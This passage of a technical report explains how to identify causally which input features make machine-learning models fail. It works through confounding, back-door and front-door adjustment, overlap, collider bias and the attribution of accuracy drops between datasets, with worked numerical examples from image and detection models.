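# Causal identification of spurious features in machine learning

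## The problem and the concepts it needs

Causal identification of spurious features means finding which property of the input makes a machine-learning model fail, and showing that the available data and stated assumptions are consistent with only one answer. Most of the examples concern perception models, which take an image and return a judgement about what it shows.

In the best-known example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also at the seaside, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

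The three pictures suggest that the service depends on grass, but they can't establish it, because a beach photograph can also differ from a pasture photograph in the light, the distance to the animal and the animal's posture. Testing the guess requires concepts from machine learning and the theory of causation.

### How a model comes to depend on grass

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cow" or "camel". Its developers fit it to training data, which are examples with the correct label attached, and then count its errors on test data that they held back. A feature is any property of an input that the model can use to predict the label: the animal's shape, its coat, the colour of the ground. The ordinary way to fit a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the function $f$ with the smallest average error over all the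 training examples pooled together:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong prediction.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture, and most camels stand in desert. The network achieves a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but then fails on easy pictures of cows on sand. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in this dataset, but its relation to the label changes under other conditions.

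The average above does not distinguish the animal from the landscape. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add that training will favour the landscape if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets with two features. One agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other agreed less often but gave the network a much stronger signal. When that signal was amplified enough, the networks relied on the less accurate feature. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the class information, an image network likewise favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the class less accurately. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does, which may be part of why networks pick them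 up.

An ordinary test will not expose the problem, because test pictures from the same pool also show cows on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues blame the common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into a training and a test part, which discards the record of where each example came from. The alternative is to keep the data separated by environment, with each environment containing data collected under one set of conditions, such as one city, camera or hospital. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass and cows are not reliably linked.

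Beery and colleagues measured how a classifier's error rate changes in a new environment. They used pictures from 20 camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, in the American Southwest. A classifier trained at some of the locations misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from locations not used in training. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably did not cause the gap. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than twice the first, so scenery outside the box cannot account for all of the gap. The camera, its angle and the lighting also change with location, and comparing two error rates does not show which of these contribute.

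### Observing a value and setting it

The camera-trap pictures are observational data, meaning that the researchers recorded them without deliberately changing anything. In such data, two quantities can correlate because a third affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, retell a case in which a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. Hospitals differ in where they place the token and in what share of their patients have pneumonia. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause that makes token position and disease correlate although neither affects the other.

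A structural equation model makes such a story exact. It gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use three variables:

$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad A = f_A(L, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, A, \varepsilon_Y)$$

In their example, $L$ is a person's education and motivation, $A$ is enrolment in a job-training programme, and $Y$ is later employment. The same equations can describe a street scene in which $L$ is day or night, $A$ is whether the car ahead has its lights on, and $Y$ is whether a detector misses that car. In each equation, the variables on the right affect the variable on the left, but not the reverse. For example, night makes drivers switch their lights on, but switching them on does not make it night.

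An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. In the model it replaces one equation. Under $do(A = \text{on})$ the second equation becomes $A = \text{on}$, whatever the hour, and the first and third stay. Conditioning on $A = \text{on}$ means something else, namely picking out those recorded scenes in which the lights happened to be on. Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Suppose half the scenes are at night, 90% of cars have their lights on at night and 10% by day, and the detector misses cars at these rates:

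| | Lights off | Lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 12% | 2% |
| Night | 40% | 30% |

Nine in ten of the scenes with lights on are night scenes, so the miss rate among them is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%. Among scenes with lights off, it is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 40% = 14.8%. If the lights were on in every scene, half the scenes would still be at night, and the miss rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%. With the lights off in every scene, it would be 26%. Turning the lights on therefore lowers the miss rate by ten percentage points, even though the raw comparison suggests that it raises the miss rate.

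In general terms, the two calculations use the same miss rates and differ in how they weight them:

$$E[Y \mid A=a] = \sum_l P(L=l \mid A=a)\, E[Y \mid A=a, L=l]$$

$$E[Y \mid do(A=a)] = \sum_l P(L=l)\, E[Y \mid A=a, L=l]$$

If $L$ had no influence on $A$, the weights would be equal and conditioning would give the right answer.

The second formula computes the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. Identification means showing that this is legitimate because the data and the assumptions determine a single answer. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines a causal quantity as identified if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for that quantity. The headlight effect is identified if the time of day is recorded, nothing else affects both headlights and misses, and every combination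 of headlights and time of day occurs, including cars without lights at night. If the time of day is not recorded, the effect is not identified, because the two raw rates, 27.2% and 14.8%, fit both the model above and a model with no confounder in which headlights themselves cause more misses. More scenes of the same kind would not help to choose between these models.

That is an instance of Pearl's general rule that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. One such assumption in the calculation, which is easy to overlook, is that setting $A$ does not change $f_Y$. Wang and colleagues warn that this is not always true of real interventions, since a treatment may change a patient's behaviour in ways the model leaves out. The same problem arises when an image editor paints headlights onto a car and leaves a visible seam.

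### Causes of the label and causes of the error

Asking which feature is responsible for a failure can mean two things. One is asking which features have a stable relation to the label. The answer depends on facts about the world and how the data were collected, such as how often photographers find cows in pastures, and not on any classifier. The other is asking which properties of a scene cause a particular trained model to err, and that answer can differ between models.

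Predictions and true labels also differ in how they are causally related to the input. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) points out that a prediction is always an effect of the input. The true label may instead be a cause of the input, as when a cow causes the cow-shaped patch of pixels, or share a common cause with it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude that one can work out how a change of inputs affects a model's output knowing only that the inputs cause the output, without a theory of how the features relate in the outside world. Their smallest example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, on data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The second input predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) generalize the point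 in *Null importance*. A feature can be irrelevant to a fitted function, to prediction or to the outcome itself, and these kinds of irrelevance coincide only under conditions that one has to state.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) show that a network can depend on one spurious feature and ignore another. They stacked two small pictures into one image. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the feature meant to determine the label. The upper picture matched the label perfectly in training, and the researchers blanked it out at test time to see whether the network had been using it. Accuracy after blanking was 98.95% when the upper picture was an aeroplane or a car, but 50.75%, about chance, when it was a handwritten 0 or 1. The vehicles and the digits were equally spurious and predicted the training label equally well. But digits are easier to learn than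 coats and dresses, and vehicles are harder, so the network depended on the digits and ignored the vehicles. (A half-blank image is itself an unusual input and could lower accuracy on its own, but blanking had almost no effect in the vehicle case.) Someone searching the training data for suspicious correlations would have flagged both features, including the one the network ignored.

Image networks can also fail for reasons other than a misleading background. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 everyday objects with no background, both upright and rotated, and asked networks and people to choose between two names for each. Five image networks made one mistake in total on the upright objects. On the rotated ones, the best network was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for chance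 and 98.9% for people with unlimited time. Since the objects were the same and had no background, only the rotation can have caused the drop. Pose is a property of the object and not a proxy for the label, so a search for misleading backgrounds would not find this problem.

The drop is overstated because the researchers chose about half of the rotated views for having fooled another network. On the remaining views, the best network scored 82%. Not all models fail on rotated objects, either. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general vision-language model from Google, got 97.7% of them right.

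### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises from chance or a confounder. Few people in machine learning use the term that way. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 4% of them. More common criteria were that the correlation fails to generalize to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one a human would not use (18%), and many papers combined several of these. Ye and colleagues use the statistical definition in one place and a definition based on whether the correlation changes when the data change in another.

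The meanings do conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which go together because the phase of the moon drives both. That correlation is spurious for a statistician, and yet a model could rely on it for centuries. A small model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the opposite conflict:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise}, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise}$$

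The first two noise terms have variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between environments, and the third has variance 1. $X_2$ is an effect of the target $Y$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in every environment. In the best linear prediction from both, the weight on $X_2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.5 when $\sigma^2$ is 1, 0.91 when it is 10, and 0.95 when it is 20. Arjovsky and colleagues call this varying correlation spurious. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that a correlation between a cause and its effect is not spurious, whichever of the two is being predicted. They therefore use the terms "invariant" and "environmental" features instead.

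This report uses the stability-based definition, in which a spurious feature predicts the label in the data at hand but its relation to the label changes under other conditions. By this definition, $X_2$ is spurious and the brightness of the night is not. The definition requires specifying which conditions count, because, as Bell and Wang note, no correlation survives every conceivable change. Grass, for example, is a good sign of a cow if all the images come from the Alps. Arjovsky and colleagues allow only changes that preserve the average of the target given its direct causes.

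### The order of work

An investigator usually starts with the most easily obtained evidence, the test results, and sorts them by scene attributes, which are recorded facts about each picture such as vehicle type, weather or time of day. This produces a list of conditions under which the model does badly, but the list is usually too long because night, rain and headlights occur together. The investigator then compares environments to look for invariance, a relation between features and label that is the same in every environment. The relation can be among measured variables or, with invariant risk minimization (IRM), in a representation learned from raw images. This addresses the question about the label. Finally, to learn what makes a given model err, the investigator has to intervene by changing one thing in a simulated or photographed scene, holding the rest fixed, and running the model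 again.

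## What test results alone can and cannot show

Suppose engineers test a detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in an image, on 1,000 vehicles and sort the results by vehicle type and time of day. This example uses invented figures. There are 200 trucks, which drive mostly at night, and 800 cars, which drive mostly by day. The detector misses 30% of vehicles at night and 5% by day, whatever their type:

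| | Missed at night | Missed by day | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 48 of 160 | 2 of 40 | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Cars | 24 of 80 | 36 of 720 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| All vehicles | 72 of 240 | 38 of 760 | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

The detector misses 25% of trucks and 7.5% of cars, although vehicle type itself does not affect detection. An engineer who saw only the last column would probably collect more pictures of trucks. If those pictures came from daytime roads, they would do little to reduce misses in the night scenes, where 72 of the 110 misses occur.

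### Adjusting for the time of day

Splitting the table by time of day removes the difference between trucks and cars. But the conclusion that vehicle type is harmless also depends on the causal assumption that time of day affects both which vehicles are on the road and how often the detector misses them. In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, one arrow runs from night to vehicle type and another from night to misses.

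A path then connects vehicle type to misses, running backwards from vehicle type to night and forwards from night to misses. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, call a path with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause a back-door path. A confounder produces its correlation along such a path. Under their back-door criterion, an analyst may adjust for a set of variables if none is a direct or indirect effect of the supposed cause and together they block every back-door path. Time of day meets this criterion because it is not an effect of vehicle type, and among night scenes alone, knowing the vehicle type reveals nothing more about the hour.

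Write $V$ for vehicle type, $N$ for day or night and $M$ for a miss. The back-door adjustment formula, which also gave the effect of the headlights, is

$$P(M \mid do(V=v)) = \sum_{n} P(M \mid V=v, N=n)\,P(N=n)$$

The formula follows from what an intervention changes. Imagine replacing every vehicle in the test set with a truck. The share of night scenes stays at 24%, because vehicles do not affect the hour. The miss rate for trucks at night and for trucks by day also stays the same, because the detector responds to a truck in the same way however the truck came to be there. Only the link between hour and vehicle type disappears. The new overall miss rate is therefore the average of the two truck rates, weighted by how common night and day are among all 1,000 vehicles:

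$$P(M \mid do(\text{truck})) = 0.24 \times 0.30 + 0.76 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

The calculation for cars has the same numbers in it and also gives 11%.

An analyst can get the same answer by weighting individual results. Night scenes make up 80% of the truck results but 24% of the whole test set, so each truck at night counts as 0.3 of a truck and each truck by day as 3.8 trucks. The 50 missed trucks then count as 48 × 0.3 + 2 × 3.8 = 22 out of 200, or 11%. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) recommend such weighted evaluations for comparing a model's performance across groups of people. They show that even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally when the groups differ in make-up, so a gap alone is weak evidence of a defect.

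When analysts weight data to compare a model's performance across groups, the variables they should weight on depend on the causal relationships. Suppose two groups of patients differ in age and blood pressure, but patients with the same age and blood pressure have the same risk in both groups. The best predictor then performs equally well on patients from either group who have the same measurements. If instead the groups differ in how common a disease is, and the disease produces the same symptoms in both, the best predictor performs equally well on patients from either group who have the same diagnosis. Data from the two situations can look much alike, but the analyst has to know which one applies.

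*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reports that a pedestrian detector performed better on people with lighter skin, then splits the results by time of day. In daytime pictures the gap was about as large as in the full set, so differences in time of day could not explain it. At night the gap reversed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which covers eight detectors, found the opposite at night. Its miss rate for darker-skinned pedestrians was 0.15 percentage points higher by day and 3.16 points higher after dark. The two studies used different detectors, and splitting results by time of day does not control for distance, clothing or street lighting, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

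Much published testing stops before this step. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares detections in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and attributes the losses to reduced visibility and changes in illumination. That is plausible, but unless the same traffic appears in each condition, the vehicles and their distances may also differ. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticizes post-test diagnostic tools in general for leaving environmental factors entangled. This includes tools that sort errors by kind, such as a badly placed box or a confusion between similar classes. A drop in accuracy between two datasets is hard to explain for the same reason, since both the traffic and the weather may have changed.

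### A repair that makes the detector worse

Mistaking a correlation for an effect can lead engineers to a harmful repair. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with made-up probabilities. A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The network in the example has three variables: weather, luminance (how much light comes from the object) and whether a camera-based detector misses the object. Weather affects the other two, and luminance also affects whether the detector misses the object.

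The detector misses 5.5% of objects overall. The probabilities they give imply these miss rates at each level of luminance:

| Luminance | Miss rate when luminance happens to be at this level | Miss rate when luminance is set to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

The detector has the fewest misses at high luminance because these scenes are more often sunny, and it does well in sun. The sun is out in 82.5% of high-luminance scenes, compared with 60% of all scenes. When the weather mix at each luminance level is adjusted to match the mix across all scenes, high luminance gives the most misses of the three levels and medium luminance the fewest.

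Suppose an engineer adds a step that changes the brightness of each picture before the detector receives it. If the engineer relies on the correlation, the step favours high brightness, and the miss rate rises from 5.5% to 5.66%. A step based on the causal calculation mostly moves bright pictures towards medium brightness, and the miss rate falls to 5.39%. Both changes are small.

The calculation depends on weather being the only confounder. It also treats changing a picture's brightness in software as equivalent to changing the light itself. This is doubtful for a dark picture, because brightening it also amplifies the camera's noise. Gansch and colleagues say that their approach still needs validation on data from a real system.

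A larger constructed example gives two estimates of how much removing occlusion, the hiding of one object behind another, would reduce the miss rate. Dividing the overall miss rate by the rate in scenes that happen to have no occlusion suggests a 2.49-fold improvement. Dividing it by the rate under an intervention that removes occlusion gives a 1.97-fold improvement. The observational figure is too high because dense traffic and small objects make occlusion more likely and also cause misses in other ways.

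### When trucks drive only at night

In the truck example, suppose that all 200 trucks drive at night and all 800 cars drive by day. The detector misses 60 trucks (30%) and 40 cars (5%). The 25-point difference could equally be due entirely to night, entirely to vehicle type, or to a mixture, such as 15 points from night and 10 from being a truck.

Any dataset in which trucks appear only at night and cars only by day is equally probable under each of these explanations. Testing a million such vehicles instead of a thousand would therefore let the engineers estimate the 30% and 5% miss rates more precisely, but it would not help them determine which explanation is true. The explanations differ only in their predictions about vehicles that are absent from the data. The night explanation predicts that the detector would miss 5% of trucks by day, and the truck explanation predicts 30%.

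Statistical software may still return an answer. For example, a regression that penalizes the sum of squared coefficients will divide the effect equally between two identical columns labelled "truck" and "night". The penalty causes this equal split, so the split is not evidence about the effect of trucks.

The adjustment formula fails here because it needs the miss rate of trucks by day, and there are none. The missing condition is overlap, also called positivity. In the notation of *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), $e(X)$ is the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded variables $X$, and overlap requires

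$$0 < e(X) < 1$$

For the detector, this means that trucks and cars must each have some chance of appearing in every combination of conditions the analyst adjusts for. Without this overlap, the data give only a range for the miss rate. If time of day is the only confounder, the miss rate with a truck in every scene is 0.2 × 30% plus 0.8 times an unknown rate between 0% and 100%, so it lies between 6% and 86%.

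Weak overlap is a milder form of the problem. The original table has only 40 trucks by day, but their miss rate carries 76% of the weight in the adjusted rate for trucks. One more miss among them would raise the adjusted rate from 11% to 12.9%.

Adjusting for more of the recorded attributes can help guard against confounding, but each added variable makes overlap harder to satisfy, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of vehicles in the example. With enough detail about the road, hour and weather, an analyst could almost always guess whether the vehicle is a truck, which is the situation that overlap rules out. D'Amour and colleagues study a strict version of overlap, in which the probability must stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and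 1. They prove that this limits how far the two groups can differ in the average values of the recorded variables, and that the limit tightens as the number of variables grows.

An analyst can partly check overlap by counting, but cannot check the absence of hidden confounders this way. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are impossible from those that are rare or missing by chance. A trailer parked without its tractor has no headlights, so the effect of switching them on is undefined. If daytime scenes with trucks are rare or missing, more recording may be enough. In a city that bans trucks by day, more recording will not help, but a simulator can supply the missing scenes, as one does for the undetected truck in *Causal Scene BERT*.

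An analyst can also restrict the comparison to conditions in which both vehicle types occur. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that this changes the question. If trucks drive only at night and cars drive at all hours, comparing night scenes estimates the effect of being a truck at night, but not during the day.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

In the original table, the engineers had recorded the time of day. Had they not, the numbers would have contained no warning. Megiddo (2023), in *On the Use of Generative Models in Observational Causal Analysis*, gives a compact example with two yes-or-no variables, $X$ and $Y$. Each is "yes" half the time, and they agree in 90.5% of cases. A model in which $X$ causes $Y$ fits these figures. So does a model in which a hidden variable $Z$ comes first, and $X$ and $Y$ each independently match it 95% of the time, because

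$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

If $X$ causes $Y$, switching $X$ from "no" to "yes" raises the chance of $Y$ from 9.5% to 90.5%. If $Z$ causes both, switching $X$ leaves the chance of $Y$ at 50%.

As with the headlights, more data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Megiddo further argues that any dataset can be divided in many ways, and that some division, if only the trivial one by $X$ itself, will always make a correlation vanish within each part. Whether a "natural" confounder exists is therefore not a well-defined mathematical question. He also objects to drawing any causal conclusions from a fitted model, since it describes how the data arose without an intervention, not what an intervention would do. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell would reply that they supply the missing part by explicitly assuming that the intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Both positions imply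 that the engineers have to defend a claim about roads and cameras that the test results cannot establish.

The engineers can still work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose vehicle type has no effect and some unrecorded condition, which raises the miss rate equally for both types, produces the whole gap between 25% and 7.5%. Since 25 divided by 7.5 is about 3.3, the condition must be at least 3.3 times as common among trucks as among cars, and must multiply the miss rate by at least 3.3. Night easily exceeds both thresholds, since it is eight times as common among trucks and multiplies the miss rate by six. If the engineers had already adjusted for night and a gap of this size remained, they could consider whether any other candidate, such as rain or a dirty lens, is likely to be that strong.

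The front-door criterion, which *The Effects of Interventions* describes, can also get around some hidden confounders. It uses a recorded variable that lies between the cause and the effect. The paper's example uses invented data on smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with an unrecorded gene that may affect both smoking and cancer. Only 15% of smokers have cancer, compared with 90.25% of non-smokers, so smoking looks protective. But 95% of smokers have tar deposits, compared with 5% of non-smokers, and in both groups tar raises the cancer rate by five points. Combining the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer gives a cancer rate of 54.75% if everyone smoked and 50.25% if nobody did.

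The calculation requires that smoking affect cancer only through tar and that the hidden gene not affect tar directly. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes the method as rarely used in practice. The method looks hard to apply to cameras. Pixels meet the first requirement, because everything about a scene reaches the detector through them, but they fail the second when a hidden condition such as haze changes them directly.

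### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Adjusting for every variable that correlates with both vehicle type and misses is not a reliable way to remove hidden confounding. Pearl explains that a variable on the causal path from vehicle type to misses also correlates with both. Suppose long trucks often extend beyond the edge of the picture, and the detector misses objects that are cut off. Comparing trucks and cars that are equally cut off would make the difference in miss rates disappear, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the detector handles trucks as well as cars. The back-door criterion excludes this adjustment because being cut off is an effect of being a truck.

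The same variable can be a good control for one question and a bad one for another. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to do worse on people seen from the side and on people with their legs together, and hidden lower-body joints reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. To check that pedestrian size did not explain these results, the researchers repeated their evaluations on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall, about half of the total.

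Comparing only people of equal height in pixels is a sensible check when studying pose, because height in pixels depends mainly on distance. It would be questionable when comparing children with adults. Children are shorter, so matching on height removes part of the effect of being a child. The check also does not account for everything that goes with pose. A pedestrian with legs together is usually standing still, perhaps between parked cars, and one with hidden ankles is often behind another object.

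Adjustment can even create a correlation where none existed. This can happen when the variable adjusted for is a collider, meaning that two other variables both affect it. Suppose the route influences whether a truck appears and a dirty lens causes misses, but the route and the state of the lens are unrelated. Before each drive, a supervisor flags the recording for review if the route is industrial or the lens is dirty. Flagged recordings from ordinary routes must therefore have a dirty lens. Ordinary routes have more cars, so adjusting for the flag makes cars seem harder to detect, a bias that the raw comparison did not have.

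Statisticians call this M-bias, after the shape of its graph. A common rule of thumb is to adjust for whatever precedes the treatment, and following it here would introduce the bias, because the flag precedes the drive. Researchers dispute how much M-bias matters in practice. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) reviews earlier calculations and simulations in which the bias was small in many realistic settings. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) reports the same, except when dependencies are strong and relations are non-linear. The exception applies to the example because the flag depends strongly on both of its causes.

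Adjusting for a variable that affects only the supposed cause can also do harm. Suppose a delivery permit determines which roads trucks may use but does not affect visibility. Adjusting for the permit removes harmless variation in where trucks appear, so any remaining hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of the variation that is left. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* finds that such an adjustment increases the bias if some confounding remains, and makes the estimate less precise whether or not it does. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, show how to use causal graphs to sort helpful controls from harmful ones.

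A single regression containing every scene attribute therefore will not usually give the effect of each. The engineers should adjust for the hour when estimating the effect of vehicle type, but they should not adjust for vehicle type when estimating the total effect of the hour, because the hour influences which vehicles appear.

### Studying only the failures

Engineers often begin with a folder of failures, because those are the scenes they want to fix. In the truck example, the folder would hold 60 missed cars and 50 missed trucks, and 38 of these 110 misses would come from daytime. Cars outnumber trucks in the folder because there were more cars to detect, even though the detector missed a smaller share of them. Similarly, a harmless attribute present in 95% of all scenes will be present in about 95% of failures.

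Comparing failures with each other is no safer. Suppose glare and heavy rain each occur in 10% of scenes, independently, and either one always causes a miss. Nothing else does. Among 10,000 scenes:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 100, all missed | 900, all missed |
| No glare | 900, all missed | 8,100, none missed |

Glare is present in 1,000 of the 1,900 misses, or about 53%. It is present in only 100 (10%) of the 1,000 misses with rain, but in all 900 misses without rain. An engineer who had only the misses would find a strong negative correlation between rain and glare, and might suppose that rain protects against glare. In the full set, though, 10% of scenes have glare whether or not it rains. The correlation arises because a miss is a collider, and keeping only the misses conditions on it.

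Epidemiologists know this as Berkson's paradox. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* describes a close parallel in studies that use death certificates to study the association between cancer and suicide. Both can cause death, and the data include only people who have died, so this selection can strengthen or reverse the association in the whole population.

A car fleet that saves a recording only when the driver takes over from the automated system would produce the same kind of data. Engineers could estimate how common each condition is overall if they also saved a random sample of uneventful drives and knew what share of each kind of drive they had saved. Pfohl and colleagues warn that selection bias also makes the remedies, results by group and tests of conditional independence, unreliable unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the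 data were selected.

### Why correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient

These problems all involve explaining an existing correlation, but a feature can also matter without correlating with the outcome. Eisenstein (2022) demonstrates both possibilities in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using short restaurant reviews. Each review has a subject such as "the pizza", a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The label is positive or negative sentiment, which by construction depends only on the verb and the adjective.

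Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" in any review would not change the label. This is the same kind of confounding as in the truck example.

Conversely, a feature can affect the outcome without being correlated with it. Suppose four kinds of review are equally common: "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". The first and last are positive. Half the reviews containing "delicious" are positive, as are half of those containing "wasn't". Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, yet changing either one reverses it. Similarly, if a detector missed dark cars at night and white cars in snow, colour could show no overall correlation with misses, given the right balance of scenes,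 although repainting a car would often change the result.

Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed that in language tasks all simple correlations between single input features and labels are spurious. Eisenstein responds by showing that even in his small grammar, every such correlation disappears only if several probabilities balance exactly. In realistic data, almost every feature will therefore correlate with the label to some extent, and "pizza" and "delicious" may do so equally strongly. Telling them apart requires knowing that people can disagree about pizza while agreeing on what "delicious" means.

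Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without such domain knowledge. Nobody can write down a complete causal model of language, and surely not of street scenes either, but partial knowledge can be enough for a useful test. He gives the example that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names, even if some actors appear in better films. Similarly, a truck remains a truck after dark, so a correct vehicle detector should find it day or night.

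## Explaining a drop in accuracy between two datasets

Partial causal knowledge also helps engineers work out how much each difference between two cities contributes when a detector is less accurate in one than in the other. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for calculating these contributions from a known causal graph of the recorded variables. It adapts the method from *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which explains changes in the data, whether or not they affect a model.

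Here is an invented example. A detector's accuracy falls from 94% in its home city to 80% in a new one. Every picture shows one vehicle, and the engineers recorded whether it was day or night:

| | Home city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures taken at night | 20% | 60% |
| Missed by day | 5% | 5% |
| Missed at night | 10% | 30% |
| Missed overall | 6% | 20% |

The new city has more night traffic, and its poorly lit streets make the night pictures darker. The detector is the same in both cities.

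### Splitting the data into mechanisms

The causal graph has one arrow, from time of day $T$ to picture $X$. It splits the joint distribution into two factors:

$$P(T, X) = P(T)\,P(X \mid T)$$

Each factor is a mechanism, meaning the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. A larger graph has one factor for every variable. In the example, both mechanisms changed, $P(T)$ because of the driving hours and $P(X \mid T)$ because of the street lighting. Pictures in the new city would be darker on average even if only the hours had changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) likewise distinguishes a variable whose own mechanism changed from one whose distribution changed only because its causes did.

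The data alone are not enough to split the drop in accuracy between mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts $y$ as $\phi x$. Suppose $x$ causes $y$, and the average of $x$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. The model's squared error changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2 - \mu_1^2)$. If instead $y$ causes $x$ and the average of $y$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, the error changes by the same amount. The change is due to the mechanism for $x$ in the first case and the mechanism for $y$ in the second, and the analyst needs the causal graph to know which case applies.

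### Building a dataset that nobody collected

A hybrid distribution takes some mechanisms from the new data and the rest from the old. If $S$ is the set of mechanisms to shift, then

$$P_S(v) = \prod_{i \in S} P^{\text{new}}(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i) \prod_{i \notin S} P^{\text{old}}(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i)$$

where $\text{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of variable $i$. The example has two hybrids. With the new city's hours and the home city's lighting, the detector would miss 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8% of vehicles. With the home city's hours and the new city's lighting, it would miss 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

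Nobody has pictures from either hybrid, so the engineers reweight the pictures from the home city, as they did earlier with trucks and cars. To change only the mix of day and night, they count each night picture as 0.6/0.2 = 3 pictures and each day picture as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 pictures.

Shifting $P(X \mid T)$ is harder, because no two pictures are alike and there is nothing to count. Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to guess which dataset an example came from. Suppose the engineers pool 1,000 pictures from each city. The pool has 600 night pictures from the new city and 200 from the home city, so the odds that a night picture comes from the new city are 3 to 1. For one particular dark street, a classifier that sees the picture puts the odds at 9 to 1. The weight is 9 divided by 3, because pictures like this one are three times as common among the new city's night pictures as among the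 home city's. In general,

$$w_i = \frac{P(\text{new} \mid v_i, \text{pa}_i)}{P(\text{old} \mid v_i, \text{pa}_i)} \bigg/ \frac{P(\text{new} \mid \text{pa}_i)}{P(\text{old} \mid \text{pa}_i)}$$

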